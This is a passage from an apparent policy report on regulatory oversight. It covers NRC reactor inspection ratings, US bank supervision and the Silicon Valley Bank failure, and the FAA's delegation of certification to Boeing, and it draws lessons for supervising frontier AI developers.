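When inspectors find a fault, analysts ask how much it raised this figure above the plant's normal level. The fault must come from something the company did badly. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), which is Chapter 0609 of the agency's inspection manual, gives the example of a safety pump that doesn't work. The broken pump is only the consequence. The company's failing might be that it never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure. The chapter sets these thresholds:

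| Colour | Significance | Added core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) |
| White | Low | More than 1 and up to 10 in a million (10⁻⁵) |
| Yellow | Moderate | More than 10 and up to 100 in a million (10⁻⁴) |
| Red | High | More than 100 in a million |

A parallel scale, with thresholds ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early. Faults too trivial for the green category count as minor and do not become findings.

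### One faulty pump

The following figures are invented, but the method is the NRC's. Suppose that an emergency pump fails a test because the maintenance procedure left out a step. Emergencies that need the pump occur about once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. If the pump does not run, everything else that could cool the core fails one time in 1,000. For as long as the pump is broken, it therefore adds

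0.04 × 1/1,000 = 0.00004

to the core damage frequency, or 40 in a million per year. This slightly overstates the increase, because even a well-maintained pump sometimes fails.

The NRC then accounts for how long the pump was out of action, including repair time. If the pump was out for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the added risk is 8 in a million and the finding is white. If the company had caught the fault within a week, the added risk would have been about 0.8 in a million and the finding green.

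Often nobody knows exactly when a pump stopped working. If it last passed a test 146 days before its repair, analysts would typically assume that it broke about halfway through that period, which gives the 73 days. But if maintenance records showed that workers had damaged it immediately after that test, it would have been out of service for all 146 days. The added risk would then be 16 in a million, and the finding would be yellow.

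The company might argue instead that its operators could have connected a portable pump nine times out of ten. If the NRC accepted this, the 8 in a million would fall to 0.8 in a million and the finding would be green. The outcome then depends on how reliably operators would act in an emergency that this plant has probably never had. A risk model shows what the two sides disagree about, but it cannot always settle the disagreement.

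A company facing a colour more serious than green can argue its case at a public conference or in writing, and can later appeal. The NRC aims to settle the colour within 255 days of identifying the problem, and backdates it to the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem to the company. A problem presented in mid-May might not receive its colour until the following January. The colour would then be backdated to 1 April, but the plant's published rating could have been too favourable for most of a year.

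### The action table

Once a finding has its colour, a table that the NRC calls the Action Matrix largely determines the agency's response. This is a simplified version of the table in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), Chapter 0305 of the manual, as revised in May 2026:

| Column | Findings and indicators | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green, apart from white findings that the company identified itself | Routine inspection |
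| 2 | One or more other white results | An extra inspection of how the company explained and fixed the problem |
| 3 | One yellow | A deeper inspection, including an independent check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more yellow, or one red | A broad inspection that includes safety culture, an improvement plan and normally a meeting with the commissioners within six months |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | An order to shut down |

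If an NRC inspector found the pump fault and the finding was white, a plant with an otherwise clean record would move from Column 1 to Column 2. If the company found it instead, the plant would stay in Column 1. A yellow finding would put the plant in Column 3, and a second yellow finding while the first was still open would put it in Column 4.

The table addresses the delays that GAO criticised. Managers no longer have to decide whether a plant looks bad enough for extra inspection. A company's promises are not enough to end that inspection, and a finding stays open until the company has met all the inspection's objectives. A plant in Column 4 must also complete a list of agreed improvements before it can leave the column, even if inspectors have closed every finding. The agency's top staff official must approve any exception to the table and inform the commissioners.

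The NRC still relies on judgement in the two worst columns. It puts a plant in Column 5 when it concludes that it lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public, not when findings reach a set number. For a plant in Column 4, the agency may consider a shutdown order but does not have to issue one.

### Which parts need a risk model

Core damage frequency mainly determines the colours of findings in the three cornerstones that concern the reactor itself. In emergency planning, radiation protection and security, the NRC relies largely on written criteria. It also has a procedure for assessing faults by qualitative judgement when its usual methods do not fit.

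Written criteria let the NRC grade faults that have no clear effect on the core. However, changing those criteria can make a grade more lenient without any new estimate of risk. Until August 2026, for example, a finding about workers' radiation exposure could be graded more serious than green if the plant had created a substantial potential for overexposure or had compromised its ability to assess workers' doses. NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed both grounds for a higher grade. The NRC now uses these problems only to help show that a fault is more than minor.

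The action table works with colours from any source, so it needs no risk model. This could matter for rating AI developers. But it also means that a white finding about security counts the same as a white finding about a pump, although no common measure shows that the two are equally dangerous.

### Green results and weak measures of safety culture

Nearly all indicators are green nearly all the time. This may be because plants are run well, because companies know the thresholds and take care to stay within them, or both. An indicator that almost never changes cannot do much to separate good plants from mediocre ones or give early warning of trouble. Inspection findings gave no better warning at Davis-Besse, which was in the best column until workers discovered the hole in its reactor vessel head.

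The NRC checks whether its ratings should have changed sooner. Its 2022 procedure for inspecting plants in Column 4 requires inspectors to ask whether the NRC's rating system "appropriately monitored and responded to" the plant's earlier decline. By then, however, the plant has already reached the last column in which it may operate.

Safety culture, meaning how seriously a company's managers and staff take safety in their daily work, has been especially hard to rate. GAO's 2006 report *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* called this a significant weakness of the system, and the NRC began revising its rules that year.

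Inspectors now note when a finding reflects poor human performance or poor handling of known problems. Under the NRC's current rules, 20 human performance findings in a year, or 12 findings about handling problems, indicate a pattern. The agency opens a formal issue if the pattern appears in three consecutive half-yearly reviews. The threshold is lower when employees are afraid to speak up, and one such finding can be enough if it affects several people.

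Even a formal issue does not change the plant's column. The NRC can ask for an independent assessment of safety culture, and if the problem persists, senior officials can meet the company's board. These steps may help, but they depend on counting findings, and since 2026 the NRC has recorded fewer minor problems as findings. As a result, the count could miss the accumulation of small failures it is meant to reveal.

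### A more lenient table in 2026

Several changes to the NRC's action table took effect in May 2026. Gavrilas (2025), as the agency's senior staff official, had proposed them "for greater efficiency" in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, and the commissioners approved them in January 2026.

One change exempts white findings that a company identifies itself. A commissioner argued, in a vote published by the NRC, that this encourages companies to look for problems and fix them promptly. That is a reasonable aim, because a company has less reason to look for faults if it expects the same mark whether it reports them or an inspector finds them. Inspectors will still check the repair. The drawback is that two plants with the same fault can end up in different columns depending on who noticed it first.

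The other main change is harder to defend. The NRC's January decision makes clear that several white findings can no longer add up to Column 3. Previously, three white results in one cornerstone were enough. Now a plant with six pump faults, each adding 8 in a million to the risk, would remain in Column 2. Together the faults would add at least 48 in a million, and a single fault of that size would be yellow. The risk could be higher if several pumps were out at once, since each might be the backup for another. In the NRC's defence, a white finding by definition describes acceptable performance, and a company with several in one cornerstone must look for a common cause. But a series of modest failures may be the first sign of a company in decline, and the table now gives such a series less weight.

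Companies had long wanted less inspection. Power Magazine reported their complaint that routine inspection hours had grown by about 30 per cent since 1999. The 2026 cuts, the new table and the higher threshold for recording findings make ratings hard to compare over time, because a plant could now move to a better column without improving. The core-damage thresholds for white, yellow and red findings did not change.

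The NRC has also reduced its checks on the rating system itself. According to Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024*, staff asked to suspend some of this work, including the annual report to the commissioners, because it overlapped with a review ordered by Congress. The commissioners agreed. The commissioner who welcomed the exemption for self-identified faults also wanted staff to make future changes to the system without a vote and inform the commissioners afterwards. This would let engineers correct a poor indicator sooner, but it would also make it easier to relax the ratings unnoticed.

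### The industry's confidential scores

Nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after they learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could damage them all. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. INPO then gives the plant a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

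The scores put pressure on chief executives, who have the most power to change a plant. They meet every year and learn how their plants compare with those of their peers. An executive with a poor score has to face others whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners run jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the scores when it sets premiums, so a poor score can cost a company money even without an accident.

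INPO also examines how well managers lead a plant, a subject the NRC has mostly avoided. The NRC's inspection guidance included an assessment of management until the agency dropped it in the early 1990s. Officials and companies told GAO that competent management was the company's responsibility and that the NRC lacked the skills to judge it. Yet when a plant declined, the NRC often blamed poor management in its own reviews.

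INPO's supporters say its teams can assess management because the results are secret. Employees will tell a visiting engineer about a bad manager or a near miss if they do not expect it to come up in a newspaper or in court. Companies also worried about how a regulator would use such information. In 1986 INPO urged the NRC not to adopt its own set of performance indicators for formal regulatory use and offered industry data instead. NRC inspectors can read INPO's reports at the plants, but the public cannot, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with good scores are safer or whether INPO notices a decline before the NRC does.

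The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure has limits. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner did not correct the problems. In 1987 the NRC found control room staff sleeping on the job and ordered the plant to close. As of GAO's 1997 report, it was the only operating plant the NRC had ever ordered to shut down. INPO then took its criticism of the company's top managers to the board, and in 1988 the chief executive and the president left. The industry's pressure helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had ordered the shutdown, which INPO had no power to do.

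## Bank examiners in residence and the ratings they give

American banks also receive confidential scores, but theirs come from the government, which can act on them. The scores draw on the work of examiners who follow each of the largest banks all year, sometimes from offices inside the bank. Economists have estimated how much this supervision achieves. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published documents that it normally keeps secret, so outsiders can see what its examiners knew and when.

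### A team for each large bank

The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, and some banks directly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and state regulators supervise most of the rest.

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised its teams in 2014. Teams for the most important firms had 9 to 21 people, averaging 13. On average, another nine specialists worked with each team on particular risks, such as borrowers defaulting or the firm running short of cash, bringing the total to about 22 people per firm. At that level, five frontier developers would need about 110 supervisors, slightly more than the earlier estimate of 75 to 100.

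A senior officer leads the team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board. Other members analyse the firm's finances, study how its main businesses make money, or look at how it governs itself. Each meets regularly with the executives responsible for the same subject. A supervisor might ask an executive, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Team members often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

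Between meetings, the team reads the firm's internal reports. It pays particular attention to what managers send the board, since this shows what the directors knew when they made a decision. The team cannot study all the material closely, so it mostly looks for changes.

When something worries the resident examiners, they can open a formal examination. They notify the firm, write down the questions they want to answer, test a sample of transactions and report their conclusions. This can take a long time to start and finish, so teams often prefer a less formal review that looks at much the same things.

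Most findings take one of two forms. A "matter requiring attention" must be fixed within a reasonable time, and a "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 ordinary findings and 160 urgent ones to its most important firms, but took only about 20 formal enforcement actions. About 660 of the ordinary findings were still open at the end of that period, and those that firms had resolved took an average of 1.4 years. A large bank therefore usually has many unresolved findings, so it is hard to tell from the number alone whether the bank is in trouble.

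Each year, every team identifies the main risks at its firm and writes a work plan, which the firm does not see. About half the work concerns that firm alone, and the rest compares several firms. At the end of the annual cycle, the team proposes ratings, which colleagues challenge. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve then makes the final decision, usually considering all the large firms together so that a rating means the same thing at each firm.

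### Offices inside the bank

For about a decade, the New York Fed's teams spent around 90 per cent of their working hours at the firms they supervised. In 2014 the share fell to about 55 per cent because the New York Fed was moving them permanently to its own offices. Eisenbach and colleagues give several reasons for the move: supervisors could now read a bank's internal systems remotely, they would learn more from colleagues who covered other banks, and the distance would help them stay independent.

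The OCC has kept its examiners at the banks. Supervisors from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority instead visit for meetings and reviews, and can require a bank to pay for an investigation by an outside expert.

Neither approach prevented disaster in 2008. The British government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland, and the US government had to rescue Citigroup, which had resident examiners. The comparison is crude because the two countries' banks and rules differed in many other ways, but it gives no reason to think that stationing examiners at a bank makes the decisive difference.

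### Six components and a composite

American regulators rate every insured bank under a system called CAMELS, after the initials of its six components.

| Component | What examiners ask |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | How large a loss could the bank absorb? |
| Asset quality | How likely are borrowers to repay? |
| Management | Do directors and managers understand and control the bank's risks? |
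| Earnings | Does the bank make enough profit, and will the profit last? |
| Liquidity | Could the bank pay depositors who wanted their money back? |
| Sensitivity to market risk | How much would the bank lose if interest rates or market prices moved? |

The system dates from 1979, and regulators added the sixth component in 1996. Examiners score each component from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), then set a composite on the same scale by judgement rather than by averaging. Under the traditional rules, they give management special consideration. In August 2022, for example, Silicon Valley Bank had a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else. The average was about 2.2, but the bank's composite was 3.

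The step from 2 to 3 matters most. A bank with a composite or management rating of 3 or worse no longer counts as "well managed", and its parent company may be unable to enter new lines of business or make certain acquisitions until the bank improves. The bank can also expect more frequent examinations, higher deposit insurance premiums and more difficulty getting approval for mergers and new branches. At 4 or 5, it joins the FDIC's list of problem banks. The FDIC publishes the number of banks on the list but not their names.

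In 2018, the Federal Reserve introduced a separate rating for holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets. Capital, liquidity, and governance and controls each receive one of four grades: "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations", "Deficient-1" or "Deficient-2". There is no composite rating. Until 2025, a company with even one deficient grade lost its "well managed" status.

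### Ratings that nobody may publish

These ratings are confidential supervisory information, so a bank may not reveal its own to investors, journalists or customers. The same applies to most findings and some agreements to correct problems. The secrecy encourages candour and lets examiners write bluntly about a bank without setting off a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same.

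The secrecy also limits what regulators can do. While Federal Reserve officials were discussing a downgrade of Silicon Valley Bank, its chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised it. Officials considered removing him but, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, left him there partly because his removal might have revealed confidential information and signalled that the bank was in decline (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

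Confidential documents can also be valuable to the banks. In 2014 Goldman Sachs dismissed a banker who had worked as an examiner at the New York Fed and had obtained confidential papers from a former colleague there. Both men later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and Goldman paid tens of millions of dollars in penalties.

### Evidence that examination changes banks

Examiners spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so it is hard to measure the effect of supervision by comparing closely supervised banks with others. Three studies avoid this problem in different ways.

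*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied banks chartered by a state rather than the federal government. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how each treated the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital during the federal turns, which suggests that tougher examiners changed banks' behavior as well as their ratings. In states with more lenient examiners, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid.

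A bank's rating depended partly on whose turn it was to examine the bank. This is good evidence that examiners matter, but it also weakens the case for relying on any one rating.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest firms in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts with similar but lower-ranked firms in other districts. The Federal Reserve gives extra attention to the largest firms in each district, and a firm that ranks among the top five in one district might rank much lower in another with bigger competitors. The more closely supervised top-five firms made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

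The third study examines a sudden weakening of supervision. In 1983 the regulator of savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Roughly three-quarters of the supervisory staff did not move, and examinations became less frequent until the office could hire replacements. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that, compared with similar lenders elsewhere, those in the region grew faster, took greater risks, especially in property, and later failed at greater cost to the public.

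The move had nothing to do with how risky the lenders were, which makes this the most convincing of the three studies. The size of the effect it found is harder to apply elsewhere, because many savings and loans in the 1980s had little of their own money left to lose and the government insured their deposits, so their owners had unusually strong reasons to gamble.

Together the studies make it likely that more and tougher examination leads banks to take less risk. They provide much less evidence on ratings, or on whether supervisors need an office at the bank. An older study, Cole and Gunther's *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), suggests that a rating can go out of date quickly. It found that if examiners had not visited a bank for more than about six months, a statistical model using the bank's published accounts usually predicted failure better than the rating did.

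### Capture at the New York Fed

After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to investigate why its supervisors had not done more. He interviewed about two dozen people, mostly staff. His 2009 report described a culture in which employees were afraid to speak up, deferred too much to the banks, and softened their concerns until everyone could agree. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would ask difficult questions and encouraging them to do so.

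Two years later, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in banking compliance, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She came to believe that her colleagues were too gentle with the firm and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released parts of the recordings in 2014.

In one recording, examiners discuss a deal in which Goldman would help a Spanish bank, Santander, appear to have more capital. The head of the team calls it "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman, one examiner worries that pressing too hard could discourage the firm from disclosing such deals in future. The worry is not obviously corrupt, since supervisors do rely on banks to be candid, but that reliance can become a reason not to use what they learn.

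Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion and dismissed her after seven months when she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it dismissed her because of her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, mainly because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover the kind of guidance in dispute. It did not decide which account was right. Her recordings cover only one team over a few months, but they closely match what Beim had heard from others.

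The OCC had weaknesses too. GAO found in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) that the agency had policies to reduce capture but needed to document its examiners' decisions better and manage conflicts of interest more carefully. If a manager softens a finding and nobody records why, an outsider cannot tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a favour to the bank.

Research on banking offers only limited support for the common fear that examiners go easy on banks where they hope to work. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, followed the careers of US bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This fits the idea that banks hire them for their knowledge of complex rules rather than as a reward for leniency. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*,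 found that financial firms tended to become less risky after hiring former regulators.

These studies look at overall patterns and could miss favours that individual examiners do. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. They had data on many separate decisions by each official, which bank researchers rarely have. Beim and Segarra described a different problem. Their colleagues seem to have deferred to banks because of daily contact and pressure to agree, which can happen even if nobody wants a job at a bank.

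### How well the remedies work

The Federal Reserve requires the leaders of its supervisory teams to move to another firm at least every five years, and the New York Fed applies the limit to the rest of the team as well. The leaders covering its most important firms had stayed for an average of only 2.3 years. Little direct evidence exists on whether rotation reduces capture. The study of alternating federal and state examiners shows that a new examiner can reach a different judgement, but those examiners also worked for different agencies with different habits. And 2.3 years may be too short to understand a company with hundreds of thousands of employees.

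Cooling-off periods are meant to discourage examiners from doing favours for banks that might later hire them. Under federal law, a senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank cannot take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the rule to more of its staff. If banks mainly hire examiners for their expertise, the rule probably prevents few favours, but a one-year ban also does little harm. A much longer ban could deter the specialists a regulator most needs to recruit.

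The evidence for horizontal reviews is better. Banking regulators use them to run stress tests, in which each bank estimates its losses in the same imaginary recession. *The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-wide Stress Test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that banks in the 2016 European test later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that did not take part. The effect was stronger where supervisors had questioned a bank's figures more intensively. The study did not measure capture, but a supervisor who has seen how ten banks handle a problem is less likely to accept one bank's assurance that everyone does it that way.

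Moving examiners out of the bank is the most uncertain remedy, because distance can also weaken supervision. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* that after a regulator closed a nearby field office, banks paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail than similar banks whose supervisors had not moved. The New York Fed's teams only moved across the city and could still read the banks' systems, so their supervision may have weakened much less. No comparable study shows that the move made them more independent.

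### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and the funds that invested in them. Between 2019 and 2021, its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion. Most deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value, and the bank would have to take the loss if withdrawals forced it to sell them.

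On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after that. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve reviewed its own performance in less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) says that the staff who wrote the review had not supervised the bank, and warns that they had the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve was still investigating itself, although the review was unusually critical. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says the bank had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar firms.

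The ratings changed much later than the findings:

| Date | What supervisors did | The bank's CAMELS ratings |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Completed the annual ratings | Liquidity 1, everything else 2 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity | No change |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit | No change |
| August 2022 | Made their first downgrade since at least 2017 | Management and composite 3, liquidity 2 |
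| November 2022 | Issued their first finding on interest rates in this period | Market risk still 2, with a downgrade to 3 planned |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials about $49 billion in client outflows | No change |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an agreement to correct the problems | Planned downgrade not yet final |

The supervisors' biggest mistake was to underestimate the danger from interest rates. The company had repeatedly exceeded its own limits for this risk since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but at first made only informal comments that did not require a response. In April 2022, managers responded to a breach by changing the assumptions in their model. They also removed hedges, which would have protected the bank if rates rose. Only one of the 31 open findings was about interest rates, while about a dozen were about computer systems, data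 and cybersecurity.

Critics see this as a failure to set priorities. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had issued findings without ranking them or directing them at the financial risks that brought the bank down. It also blamed subjective ratings, which it said often had no relation to the bank's actual risk. This criticism goes too far, because the six liquidity findings in 2021 concerned the kind of weakness that made the bank fail. But a company that receives 54 findings in about four years, as this one did, can easily treat them as a list of chores.

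### Why knowledge did not become action

Until February 2021, the company belonged to a group of regional banks that received lighter supervision, and about eight people covered it. Hours spent supervising it had fallen between 2017 and 2019, even as it grew. Then it crossed the $100 billion threshold for stricter oversight. Supervisors had been reluctant to prepare the company earlier, because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks. The Federal Reserve had no clear plan for the transfer, and it assembled a new team of up to 20 only after the company had crossed the threshold. The new team saw the problems quickly but hesitated to act.

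By autumn 2021, the new team was considering a "Deficient-1" rating for governance. It decided that it did not yet have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. The new supervisors were treating the old rating as correct until they could disprove it. Rotating supervisors is supposed to bring a fresh perspective, and it did here, but the new team was reluctant to contradict its colleagues.

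They then postponed the ratings to gather more evidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco explained in its ratings letter of August 2022 that it had wanted "to better assess the thematic root causes" of earlier findings. In November the Reserve Bank postponed the next set as well. Its *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022) told the bank that its 2022 ratings would arrive in the first quarter of 2023, to align the schedules of two rating processes. Supervisors also seem to have put off a tougher judgement on liquidity until a horizontal review planned for 2023. Horizontal reviews make ratings more consistent, but waiting for one can leave an obvious problem unaddressed.

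The downgrade of August 2022 should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement in which a bank agrees to fix specific problems. Supervisors worked on it for more than seven months, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The draft had to pass through several groups, including lawyers in Washington and the California regulator, and some of those involved wondered whether to wait for further examinations.

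The review also blames pressure from above. After 2018, staff felt that they had to reduce the burden on banks and produce more proof before criticising them, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 they told the company to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that this shift in policy made supervisors slower and less willing to escalate. The review acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much the shift mattered. The conclusion was convenient for officials who had opposed the policy, but it was based partly on interviews with the staff who had supervised the bank.

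The Federal Reserve's inspector general similarly found that, in the early years, supervision of Silicon Valley Bank had not evolved as the bank became larger and more complex (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The Federal Reserve's system for grading its own supervisors did no better. In every year from 2019 to 2022, staff in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of regional and large banks "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they praised the team covering Silicon Valley Bank for its "superior ability". Some of these staff also took part in supervisory decisions, so they were partly judging their own work.

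An earlier downgrade might not have saved the bank. The bank would have had to sell bonds at a loss or raise new capital, and either step could have alarmed depositors. But in 2021 its bonds had not yet lost much value, and correcting the problem then would have cost far less. Supervisors had the right to see almost everything and the power to demand changes, but no rule forced them to decide before they felt certain.

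### A higher bar for a bad rating

Since the failure, regulators have made it harder for a bank to receive a damaging rating. On 5 November 2025 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to change its rating system for large holding companies, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A company can now have one "Deficient-1" grade and still count as "well managed" if its other two grades are satisfactory. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, notes that a single such grade no longer restricts a company's activities and acquisitions. It also no longer creates a presumption that the Federal Reserve will take enforcement action, and supervisors now have discretion over whether to do so.

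The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025) says the change better identifies companies with enough financial and operational strength. Under the old rules, a company with ample capital and cash could still lose its "well managed" status because of weak paperwork. Michael Barr, who had overseen the Silicon Valley Bank review, cast the only vote against the change. *Fed Finalizes Revisions to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions* quotes his warning that it would "weaken large bank oversight". *Fed's new LFI regime most lenient since 2020* predicted that the change would produce the smallest share of companies classed as not well managed since at least 2020. Some of that improvement will come from the new definition, as with the changes to the nuclear ratings.

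Under the 2025 rule, a company with deficient governance can still count as "well managed". In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company received the highest grade for capital, a satisfactory grade for liquidity and a "Deficient-1" for governance, which would have been good enough under the new rule. The bank's own CAMELS rating of 3 would still have counted against the parent, but regulators have been revising the CAMELS system too.

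In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates the banking regulators, proposed the first major changes to CAMELS in 30 years. Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026) explains that examiners would no longer give management special consideration when setting the composite rating. Weak risk management would generally justify a management rating of 3 or worse only if it had created a "material financial risk". Examiners would also stop considering how well managers respond to recommendations from supervisors and auditors.

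The argument for this is reasonable, because examiners can spend too much time on policies and documents, as they arguably did at Silicon Valley Bank. A rating focused on financial danger might have directed them to the bonds. But good management is supposed to prevent a danger before it appears in the accounts. If examiners have to wait for a material financial risk, the management rating will be less useful for anticipating what could happen next.

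Nobody has agreed on what the new threshold means either. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reported that banks, credit unions and supervisors all expected the ambiguity to cause trouble. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould supported the general direction of the proposed changes but objected that the management rating often repeats problems already counted under other components (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system*, 2026).

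The FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions to CAMELS on 4 December, keeping the basic structure of six components and a composite rating. Each regulator still has to adopt them. The OCC expects to publish its own proposal. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reported that OCC examiners will use the existing system until then.

The banking industry wanted the regulators to go further. *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* (Hill, 2026) reports that in August the industry asked for tighter limits on downgrades and suggested that regulators might abolish the management rating. At Silicon Valley Bank, management was the only component that supervisors had lowered to 3 before the run. Without that rating, every component would still have been satisfactory or better on the day the bank closed.

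## Boeing and the delegation of inspection to the company's own staff

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for the government, but most of the people who check a new American airliner's design on the government's behalf work for the company that designed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years because its own staff is too small to check everything. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led Congress to tighten the arrangement. In 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight.

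### Company employees who act for the government

Federal law lets the FAA delegate to a qualified private person the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires (FAA, *Delegated Organizations*). Since 2005 it has done this largely through Organization Designation Authorization, a programme under which a company sets up a unit of its own employees to check its products against federal rules. The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2015) counted about 80 organisations with this authority. One manufacturer was approving about 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

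Boeing appointed, paid and managed about 1,500 of these employees, known as authorised representatives. In their delegated work they ultimately answer to the FAA, but their messages to the agency usually go through another company employee, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese. An FAA team approves the unit's procedures and reviews its work. The agency is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk matters and handle anything new or critical to safety itself. It also issues the type certificate, which approves the whole design.

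Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and each had a regular contact at the agency. A Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought that check was gone. The new system spared FAA specialists many queries, but it put Boeing's managers between the specialists and the people they relied on.

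### From 28 delegated tasks to 79

The fullest account of the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails and from reviews by other bodies.

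In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had at first kept control of safety documents about the plane's new flight-control software, but later delegated them to Boeing too.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 representatives. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The office covered five families of airliner, with two technical staff for each. The inspector general's figures differ slightly, and *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) gives a later count of 47, but the ratio hardly changes.

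The international panel also suspected that the office's engineers lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved in the work. When an agency delegates because it has too few experts, the experts it does have get less practice, which gives the agency more reason to delegate.

### What the FAA did not know about the software

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

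In October 2018 this happened more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The following March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

Some of Boeing's representatives had known about weaknesses in the system for years:

| When | What a representative knew | What Boeing did |
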